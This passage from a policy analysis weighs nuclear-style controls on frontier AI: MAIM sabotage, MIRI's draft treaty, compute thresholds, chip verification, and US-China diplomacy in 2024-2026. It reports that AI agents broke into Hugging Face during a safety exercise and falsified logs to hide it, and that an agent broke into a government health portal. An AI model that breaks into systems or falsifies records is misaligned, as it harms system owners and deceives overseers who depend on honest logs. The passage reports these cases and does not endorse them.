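AI researchers began proposing controls modelled on the nuclear order just as the Security Council was losing its ability to enforce that order. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in Time magazine that governments should stop all large training runs and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. In May three leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the largest projects. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in June that he would welcome such an agency if governments wanted one. In October Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison urged the United States and China to begin talks on AI arms control.

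Yudkowsky wanted a general halt. OpenAI proposed an agency that would have let projects continue if they passed inspection, so its proposal was neither a halt nor an exclusive ban. Kissinger and Allison focused mainly on what the two leading powers should agree between themselves. Two plans published in 2025 were much more detailed.

### Sabotage for rivals, denial for "rogue actors"

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a superpower would be in mortal danger if its rival built superintelligence, whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. They expect each superpower to sabotage the other's project before it gets that far, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt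 used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

A government would start by spying on the rival project, then secretly damage it, for instance by corrupting its training data. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI. The rival could bury its data centre, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this would take three to five times as long to build, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave the project vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

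For "rogue actors", chiefly terrorists who might use AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, they instead propose that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, officials would visit to check that the chips were still there, and the chips could report their location and shut down if someone moved them across a border. Governments would also agree to block the release of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They assume China would cooperate out of self-interest, much as the United States wanted Russia to keep track of its uranium after the Soviet collapse.

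Neither policy fully covers an ordinary third state like the foreign minister's, which is neither a superpower nor a terrorist group. A table in the strategy contrasts a world where even "rogue states" have AI that could be used as a weapon with a preferred world of several "responsible states", but it gives no test for telling the two kinds of state apart. The minister's country could presumably buy chips under licence and train ordinary models. If its project looked like an attempt at superintelligence, it could expect sabotage from any rival that felt threatened, but the strategy does not call on Washington and Beijing to stop it together.

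The plan is closer to an exclusive ban than to a general halt, because the leading powers keep building while others go without. But it would deny chips to only a small group, and the leading powers would themselves face the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to lead eventually to slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence, with an agreed division of the benefits. They reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because each side would break a treaty that nobody could verify.

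### What the Executive Council would control

Scher and colleagues at MIRI published their draft agreement in November 2025. It proposes monitoring chips to verify compliance. It calls for a general halt, but would give the American and Chinese governments far more control over other members than the NPT gives the nuclear powers.

The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, decides by consensus. It appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body that manages the agreement day to day, and either country can veto that body's decisions. The Council can amend the agreement without other members' consent. They may suggest changes, attend Council meetings by invitation, and take part in a review conference every three years. By contrast, an amendment to the NPT needs the support of a majority of all its members and binds only the states that ratify it. Mexico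 and Sweden could bargain over the AI agreement before joining, as they did over the NPT in 1967 and 1968, but afterwards the Council could change their obligations without their consent.

The rules for training depend on how much computation a project uses:

| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
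| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses judged safe |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

A project in the middle band cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. An Indian university that wanted to train a mid-sized language model would need both approvals, and either country's inspector could refuse. This is a condominium in the sense used here, even though India would have agreed to it by joining.

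The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The minister's training run, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall under that presumption even if her engineers only wanted a better model in their own language. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on a system's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training it.

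The unit for counting chips is the H100, an Nvidia processor released in 2022 that became a standard chip for training AI. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Each member would have 120 days to find and register every group above the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse this monitoring, but think an uncontrolled race is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands.

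### The embargo, inspections and withdrawal

Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. The Council would have to approve each transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between members, because a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

The draft also requires permission to sell non-members ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology. Manufacturers have used 28-nanometre technology since about 2011, so the rule would cover the processor in almost any recent phone or laptop. There is no presumption of denial for these chips, but a country that stayed out would still need the coalition's permission for much of its electronics.

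In a separate post about countries outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes banning imports of those countries' AI services. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for permitted work, and poorer ones would get help paying for monitoring. The team cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can treat a country that pursues dangerous technology. These examples are not very encouraging, since North Korea has nuclear weapons and inspectors have lost track of Iran's uranium.

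Members could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, known as a challenge inspection. If the Council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Scher and colleagues model this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Their draft instead lets either the United States or China block an inspection, including one on its own territory or an ally's.

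The draft partly makes up for this by letting the two governments check compliance separately, each with its own intelligence services, and by requiring the technical body to give both of them everything it learns. If China blocked an inspection, Washington could still use satellites and informants to judge compliance for itself. Other members could use their intelligence services too, but would have no right to the technical body's full findings.

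A member of the proposed agreement could leave on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This rule addresses a weakness of the NPT, since North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium when it announced its withdrawal. But a government that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply with the exit rules, so the agreement would still depend on the threat of force.

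### What Article XII permits

Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of its rules, or is about to. The member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by military means.

Force is supposed to be a last resort, so the member should first try milder measures, including an appeal to the Security Council, unless the case is urgent. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member may not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. The member must also publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions for stopping, though it can delay publication for security reasons.

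The article lets members act without the Council's prior permission. The Council reviews each action afterward and can punish a member that acted wrongly, but the draft sets no deadline for the review. Because the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could also block a finding against itself, while Japan or India could not.

Other members promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression. Every member would give in advance the kind of consent that Kennedy failed to get from Khrushchev in 1963. Washington and Beijing would each only have to stand aside while the other acted, much as Castlereagh did when Austria invaded Naples, and would not need to carry out joint attacks.

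A great power would find it harder to stand aside if the target were an ally. Suppose American intelligence concluded that a data centre in Pakistan was training a prohibited model, while China thought it was running a permitted one. Under the draft, the United States could judge the evidence itself and attack, and China would be expected to accept this until the Council had reviewed the case. Israel seems to have misjudged Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the United States could make a similar mistake because data centres look much alike from the air. A non-member has made no commitments under the draft, so it could retaliate.

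Scher and colleagues defend their bluntness by pointing out that most treaties leave such threats unstated. Stating them gives a government clearer warning of what it risks and allows the treaty to limit the use of force. They argue that the right of self-defence under the UN Charter permits early action, a claim that many international lawyers would dispute.

### How much warning a training run would give

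An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40 per cent of full speed, sixteen of them perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵, operations a second. At that rate, they need about 156 million seconds, or five years, to perform 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand chips need about three days.

Better algorithms shorten these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After three years it would have fallen by a factor of 27:

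| H100 chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for the same capability three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 67 days |
| 100 | 289 days | 11 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 26 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 2.6 hours |

These figures are fairly cautious. Scher and colleagues assume that developers use less precise arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast, and reach 50 per cent of full speed. On those assumptions, 16 chips would take two years at the start, but only 27 days after three years of threefold annual progress.

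A large project's training run gives almost no warning. Under the draft, a member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A project with 10,000 chips could exceed the limit before the explanation was due. If the minister's country has 2,000 chips, its larger run takes about 58 days, so ambassadors who arrive three weeks into it have just over five weeks to stop it. Any useful warning would have to come earlier, when a country bought the chips or built the data centre.

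A smaller project takes longer, which gives authorities more time to find it, but it is also harder to find. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can spot the power lines and the heat. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts and would fit in an ordinary room. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find every group of more than 100 chips within 100 days of the agreement taking effect, but they allow two years for the rest. A hidden group of 90 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under eleven months.

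Crossing the limit would not necessarily be dangerous. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a margin for better algorithms. The table therefore shows how much time there would be to stop a violation. The warning time before a superintelligence cannot be calculated, because nobody knows how much computation one would take.

But the safety margin would shrink every year. To keep an unmonitored group of chips five years away from the capability that originally required 10²⁴ FLOP, the Council would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about 0.6 of a chip after three years. Inspectors would then be close to checking people's gaming computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

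The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms and chips. If the restrictions slowed progress from threefold to 1.7-fold a year, the 16 chips would still need about a year after three years, instead of 67 days. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have saved about as much computation as two years of ordinary progress. The research rules would not bind countries outside the agreement, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that these countries' discoveries could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though it thinks this would take a country with few chips many years.

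### Chips compared with uranium

Physics sets a minimum on the uranium a bomb needs, so nuclear inspectors can set a threshold for concern and keep it for decades. AI inspectors would have no such fixed threshold, although chips are easier to control than uranium in other respects.

Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and an American one dominate the market for the fast memory these chips use. Pakistan built centrifuges from parts it bought through front companies, but a country could hardly assemble one of ASML's machines that way. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within several years, while enriched uranium keeps almost indefinitely. A country under an embargo would therefore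 fall further behind as its chips aged, unless it learned to make its own.

This concentration helps an embargo, but much of the supply is in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, not under the two governments that would run the Council. The nuclear suppliers had the same difficulty with France and West Germany. Taiwan is the most awkward case because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites through an agreement with the United States, even though Taiwan is not a member of the NPT. China is also developing its own chip industry, which gives it some independence from these suppliers and makes its agreement more important.

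AI chips are also much more numerous than the goods nuclear inspectors deal with. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is enough for ten projects of 10,000 chips each. The agreement would turn China from the smugglers' main customer into an enforcer, which should help a great deal. But the chips already there would still have to be found.

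Built-in controls could make the search easier, since a chip, unlike uranium, can contain a lock. The existing locks would not stop a determined government. Scher and colleagues think secure ones would take two to five years to develop and more time to install, so they would rely on inspectors at first.

### Models can be copied and sold

Once a training run has produced a model file, its owners can copy it to another country in hours, so bombing the data centre no longer removes it. Israel could destroy the Osirak reactor before it started up and know that Iraq had no spare. An attacker trying to stop an AI project would have to act before training finished, within the times in the table, and therefore often on weak evidence. Running the model still requires chips, so a chip embargo would limit how widely a country could use a copy.

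A country outside the agreement could also build on models that companies have already published, whereas no government ever published a working nuclear bomb for others to improve. Many of these models were trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can now take them back. Their rule against further training above 10²³ FLOP is meant to limit how much people can improve the models. But 16 chips could do that much training in about six months without being in a monitored facility.

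Researchers carry knowledge with them too, as A. Q. Khan did when he left the Netherlands. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that researchers who do prohibited work should risk arrest, even if they move to a country outside the agreement. It also proposes funding safer jobs for researchers, as Western governments did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

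Nuclear controls benefit from a fairly clear difference between civilian and military material. Most power stations use uranium enriched to a few per cent, while weapons generally use about 90 per cent. In AI, the same chips and methods could produce either a profitable product or the system the ban is meant to prevent. The draft tries to separate running existing models, which it allows, from training new ones. One way to enforce this is to connect the chips with slow cables, since training requires them to exchange much more data than running a model does. That works for the algorithms of 2025, but later ones might need to exchange less data.

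A halt to frontier AI would stop companies from developing their next main product, whereas the NPT let nuclear companies keep selling reactors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would hurt industry and financial markets. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also expects companies to lobby against joining an agreement if competitors in non-member countries could undercut them. Still, AI's commercial value gives the enforcers some leverage, because a country whose businesses depended on American or Chinese AI would be vulnerable to losing access, much as South Korea and Taiwan were with nuclear supplies.

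### Enforcers with their own AI

The plan by Hendrycks and colleagues is unequal in the same way as the NPT, because the leading powers would continue to develop AI that they kept from others. MIRI's draft would bar everyone from building superintelligence, which makes it fairer in principle and partly answers Jaswant Singh's complaint of "nuclear apartheid".

But American and Chinese companies could go on using the most capable existing models, while nobody could train new ones on the same scale. The minister's country could not repeat what DeepSeek did. It would have to rent a foreign model or use a published one until the halt ended, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

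The United States and China would also be the members best able to break the agreement. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so secretly building one more would have changed little. Under the AI draft, the United States and China would still have huge data centres, and 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. A secret project in either country could therefore defeat the purpose of the ban.

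Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. Each government could install switches in the other's data centres to permanently disable the chips. They could also move important AI infrastructure to other countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. This would give some third states physical control over part of the enforcers' AI, a power the NPT never gave non-nuclear states over the superpowers' weapons.

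## 2024–2026: whether Washington and Beijing could police other states together

Before sending their ambassadors to the minister together, Washington and Beijing would each need some confidence in the other on four separate points.

Washington and Beijing would each have to believe that the other was not training a banned model in secret. Otherwise China, for example, would be helping to remove every competitor except the one it feared most. Each would also have to expect the other to act against its own friends. Washington stopped acting against Pakistan in 1979, and Moscow stopped acting against North Korea in 2024.

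A partner that enforced the rules eagerly could be a problem too. China could accuse a South Korean laboratory of an illegal training run and get the United States to shut down a competitor of Chinese companies. American officials might also have to show China satellite images or intercepted messages to prove that a data centre in Pakistan was breaking the rules. China could learn from this evidence how the United States spies, or it could warn Pakistan.

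Inspections mainly help detect secret training runs. They cannot establish whether China would still act against a friendly state in five years, or what it would do with an intercept shared by the United States.

### Would each side hold back if the other did?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the two governments need less trust than most people assume. They adopt two premises of Americans who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If both hold, a rival might attack a superintelligence project before it was finished, the developers might lose control of the system, or whoever controlled it might overthrow democracy at home.

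If racing is that dangerous, each government would rather hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating a partner that cooperates. In a trust dilemma, it races only because it fears that the other is racing. They illustrate this with invented payoffs, where higher is better:

| | China holds back | China races |
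|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | Each gets 10 | US gets 0, China gets 2 |
| **US races** | US gets 2, China gets 0 | Each gets 1 |

(Their own table gives the two mixed results in the reverse of the usual order. Read in the usual order, it would make holding back the better choice even when the other side races, which contradicts their text.)

Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification could be far from perfect and that a treaty would be unlikely to need enforcement.

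The result depends heavily on the payoffs assumed. A government that expects the winner to dominate it permanently might value being left behind at −20 instead of 0. It should then hold back only if it is at least 72 per cent sure that the other side will too. If it thinks that winning the race alone would be worth 12, more than the 10 from mutual restraint, it should race whatever the other side does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

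In public, American officials talk as though they would rather win at AI than agree to mutual restraint. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters in November 2026, using his administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the talks with China, said the United States "must stay ahead." Both men may be more worried in private.

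*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would stop only if an agreement brought China's chance below 10 per cent. If the United States put its own risk at only 2 per cent, the agreement would have to bring China's chance below 2 per cent, which would require far better verification.

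The paper also says little about third parties. If ten other states could build a superintelligence, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back is about 60 per cent. That is well above the 11 per cent threshold but below the 72 per cent one, so a government that greatly feared being left behind would still want someone to stop the others.

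Katzke and Futerman suggest that once leaders understand the danger of a race, the prospect of war may be enough to enforce an agreement. Enforcement would still rely on a threat of force that someone must be willing to carry out. Washington and Beijing can make roughly equally credible threats against each other, but a weaker third country could not threaten either of them, so imposing the same arrangement on it would be coercion.

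### Gestures that an untrustworthy government would avoid

If the two governments begin with little trust, they need a way to build it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd offers one in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, a trustworthy state prefers to return cooperation and an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit it, but neither side knows which kind it is facing. Promises don't help them find out, because both kinds of state make them.

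A concession can help build trust if it is large enough that an untrustworthy state would usually refuse to make it, but small enough for a trustworthy state to risk without knowing how the other side will respond. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States is trustworthy. The United States then makes a concession that every trustworthy government would make, but only a third of untrustworthy ones would. China should raise its estimate to 75 per cent, just enough to pass the higher threshold in the example above.

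Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and let American inspectors watch. It then withdrew from Afghanistan, announced large cuts in its army and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Kydd argues that these steps reassured Western leaders because a Soviet Union that still wanted to dominate Europe would not have taken them.

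For AI, a comparable gesture might be to let Chinese inspectors into a large American data centre. That would reassure China about secret training runs there, but it would not show whether Washington would act against an ally. The United States could show that only by stopping an allied country's project before China had done anything similar.

### What inspectors could check

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher, who was also the lead author of MIRI's draft, and Thiergart examined how the United States and China might check on each other. They assumed that both governments strongly wanted an agreement, but that either might use all its resources to cheat.

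Counting chips is the easiest part. Inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. Chips could also report their own location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world. But each chip would sign its reports with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

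It is harder to check what the chips are doing. An owner could log each chip's work, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check that the log was accurate. They would need to do this in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the owner's secrets. Another method is to hinder training by allowing fast connections only within groups of, say, 128 chips and linking the groups with slow cables. This needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access.

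A more ambitious idea is to attach a tamper-proof processor to each chip to confirm what the chip is running. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also recommend interviews and whistleblower protections, which have worked in other fields. A Chinese engineer, though, would probably take a greater risk by talking than an American one.

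They conclude that the two governments could probably verify many agreements very soon if necessary, but mainly by giving inspectors a lot of physical access. Most of the less intrusive methods need years of research.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, consider useful verification against a hostile government almost impossible. They point out that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, makes a milder version of the point in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), writing that missiles are easier to count than algorithms.

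This is a strong objection to any rule about how people use AI. It is weaker against a limit on training, which depends on the number of chips and how long they run. Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors could not monitor computing time either, which is hard to reconcile with the methods above. (The passage comes from a section that, according to their own footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote.)

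Coe and Vaynman, whose work on superpower collusion was discussed earlier, give a better reason for doubt. In a later article, which Katzke and Futerman discuss, they argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal so much that they make the inspected country less safe. AI data centres could well have this problem, since armed forces and spy agencies also use them. Katzke and Futerman think governments could avoid most of it by keeping military AI out of the largest training centres, though they concede that control would become harder if developers no longer needed such large sites.

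### Whose friends would they have to stop?

In November 2026 Trump suggested that no country was close to the United States and China in AI, according to Frudd. He was probably right about the most capable models, but a ban would have to cover the next tier of developers as well:

| Country | Examples of developers | Relations with the two powers |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral AI | NATO ally of the United States |
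| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind (American-owned) | NATO ally of the United States |
| Canada | Cohere | NATO ally of the United States |
| South Korea | LG, Naver, SK Telecom | Defence treaty with the United States |
| Japan | Sakana AI, Preferred Networks, NTT | Defence treaty with the United States |
| Israel | AI21 Labs | Close American partner without a defence treaty |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute, G42 | American military partner; large trade with China |
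| Saudi Arabia | Humain | American military partner; large trade with China |
| India | Sarvam AI | Allied with neither; border dispute with China |
| Russia | Sber, Yandex | Close partner of China |

Five of the ten countries are formal American allies, and three more depend heavily on American arms. China's only defence treaty is with North Korea, which has no known frontier project. Washington would therefore have to coerce more friendly states than Beijing would. China would mainly have to deal with Russia, but Russia is about the hardest target on the list because it has thousands of nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council.

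The invented numbers from the Cold War example show the effect. Restraining an ally loses its patron 3 points. If the ally goes ahead, the patron loses 1 and the rival power loses 5. Suppose now that five American friends and one Chinese friend want to build frontier AI:

| | United States loses | China loses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody restrains anyone | 10 | 26 |
| Each restrains its own friends | 15 | 3 |

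When each side had one such ally, both gained from the bargain. Here China gains 23 points and the United States loses 5, so Washington would want something in return. China gains enough that it could offer a concession, perhaps by no longer publishing its most capable models for anyone to download and build on. But MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, expect China would see pressure over open models as a backdoor attempt to make it less competitive.

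The calculation changes if a superintelligence is as dangerous to its owner's allies as to everyone else. The United States would then lose 5 from a French superintelligence too, so stopping France would be worth a loss of 3 even without China's help. The bargain therefore looks unfair to Washington only if American leaders think allied AI is mostly harmless. Supporters of a ban think that view is mistaken, but they would have to convince the Americans of this before China's cooperation mattered much.

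Washington's allies would also be fairly easy to pressure, as South Korea was in the 1970s, because they rely on American chips, cloud companies and military protection.

### How the two governments began to talk about AI

American and Chinese officials held their first extended meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion turned to politics and trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons."

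Sullivan writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and China did not want to appear to disagree with Russia. China risked annoying a partner by agreeing to it, so by Kydd's standard the statement was slightly more than an empty promise. But neither government gave up anything it wanted to do. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each would have kept humans in charge of its nuclear weapons whatever the other did.

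In their view, talks restarted because Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. The company did not release the model to the public. It gave access to organisations that could use it to repair their systems, none of them Chinese, and turned down a request from a Chinese think tank.

Five weeks later Trump visited Xi in Beijing. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported Bessent's statement that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" away from the most powerful models. He said China was willing to discuss this because the United States was ahead. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that there would be an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The summit also created boards for trade and investment, but the Council on Foreign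 Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* predicted that the trade board would exclude AI and advanced chips.

In July nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. If similar agents broke into a Chinese power station's systems, Beijing might well think that the United States had attacked it.

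On 20 September, in New York, Bessent proposed to China's economic chief, He Lifeng, that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Days later, at the Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The American text called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

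Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. An analyst at the Brookings Institution told VOA the two governments would probably focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents.

Even a well-designed channel fails if no one answers. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

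Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to make sure AI always remained under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so it is unclear exactly what they agreed.

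The record for now ends with the Shenzhen meeting. Another meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). Sputnik Türkiye's *Trump* (2026) reported on 4 December that Trump expected China to be represented.

The incidents that prompted this diplomacy involved American companies' products. The two governments are discussing how to manage the risks from their own AI, and nothing they have announced would stop a third country from building AI.

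### Rivalry during the talks

On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent's proposal, three American government agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The method, called distillation, trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The agencies said the Chinese government likely knew. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times.

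Whoever is right, the dispute makes it harder to share intelligence. American officials who believe that China copies models through their public interfaces are unlikely to want Chinese inspectors inside the data centres. The incident channel could have the same problem, because a full warning about a dangerous AI agent would include the weaknesses it had exploited.

As Xi left Washington, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News). By November he was talking about "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd). A general halt would certainly destroy that much, but an exclusive ban would not, since American companies could carry on and would lose some foreign competitors.

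Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips. The measures also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Under a joint ban, American and Chinese officials would monitor data centres in third countries together. The United States is now trying to control those data centres to hold China back. It could use many of the same tools in a joint ban, including licences and records of who rents which chips. But it would have to use them against other countries, many of them its friends, instead of against China, and China would probably insist on being able to buy chips freely before it agreed to help.

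### What people on each side want

Chinese commentators mostly welcome the dialogue and blame the United States for the obstacles. Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that the alert system does not require strategic trust, because it starts from weaknesses both countries share. Beijing has nevertheless opposed measures that could stop it from catching up. This suggests it would be wary of a general halt while it was behind, since that would leave American companies with the better models.

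Dodge and Hochberg expect the opposite. They argue that China wants arms control because it is behind, and would use an agreement to slow the Americans while secretly continuing its own AI work. They say that American courts enforce treaties, whereas the Chinese government can make sure its companies ignore them.

Their argument about cheating applies to an exclusive ban, unlike their argument about slowing the leader, because Washington would still depend on China to police Chinese suppliers and states friendly to China. China's record on this is mixed. It cut most of its recorded trade with North Korea after 2016 but let coal barges through from 2018.

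Supporters of engagement don't propose joint policing either. MacCarthy and Schonander want officials to exchange technical advice on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, without bargaining. Each country would adopt whatever precautions it found useful. This seems achievable, but it couldn't produce a joint ban, since neither government would coerce its own friends unless the other promised to do the same. Kyle Chan of Brookings also favours dialogue, but told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

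Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, has suggested seeking agreements to limit Chinese AI and, to a lesser extent, American AI. But he told a panel that the September summit may already have achieved about as much as relations between the two countries allow, according to VOA. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

### Criminals are easier to agree about

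Bessent's protocol on non-state actors is the closest the two governments have come to jointly restricting anyone else. It is much easier to agree on than a ban on other states' AI projects, because a criminal gang has no army, no alliance with either power and no vote in the Security Council. Washington and Beijing would also both be harmed if terrorists used AI to design a pathogen. Each can act mostly at home, by protecting its companies' models from theft and arresting people who misuse them.

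None of this shows that Washington and Beijing would act together against the minister's country. Stopping her would require both governments to use pressure abroad, and to keep it up even if her country had something one of them wanted, as Pakistan did in 1979.

In practice, the line between criminals and states is less clear. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's account that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations in 2025. The United States could hardly expect China's help in catching that group. According to Frudd, Bessent claimed after Shenzhen that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models. The claim was wrong, since OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, but it suggests that he sees even the criminal threat as a reason to stay ahead of China.

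A rule meant to keep AI from criminals could also restrict states. Anyone can download an open model, so the surest way to keep one from terrorists is to stop companies from publishing it, which would also deny it to every government and university that relied on it. Private companies such as Mistral and Cohere also count as non-state actors. If Washington and Beijing decided that no non-state actor outside their own countries should train a frontier model, they could ban most of the projects in the table above without naming any state.

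## 2022–2026: how other states are responding to American and Chinese control of AI

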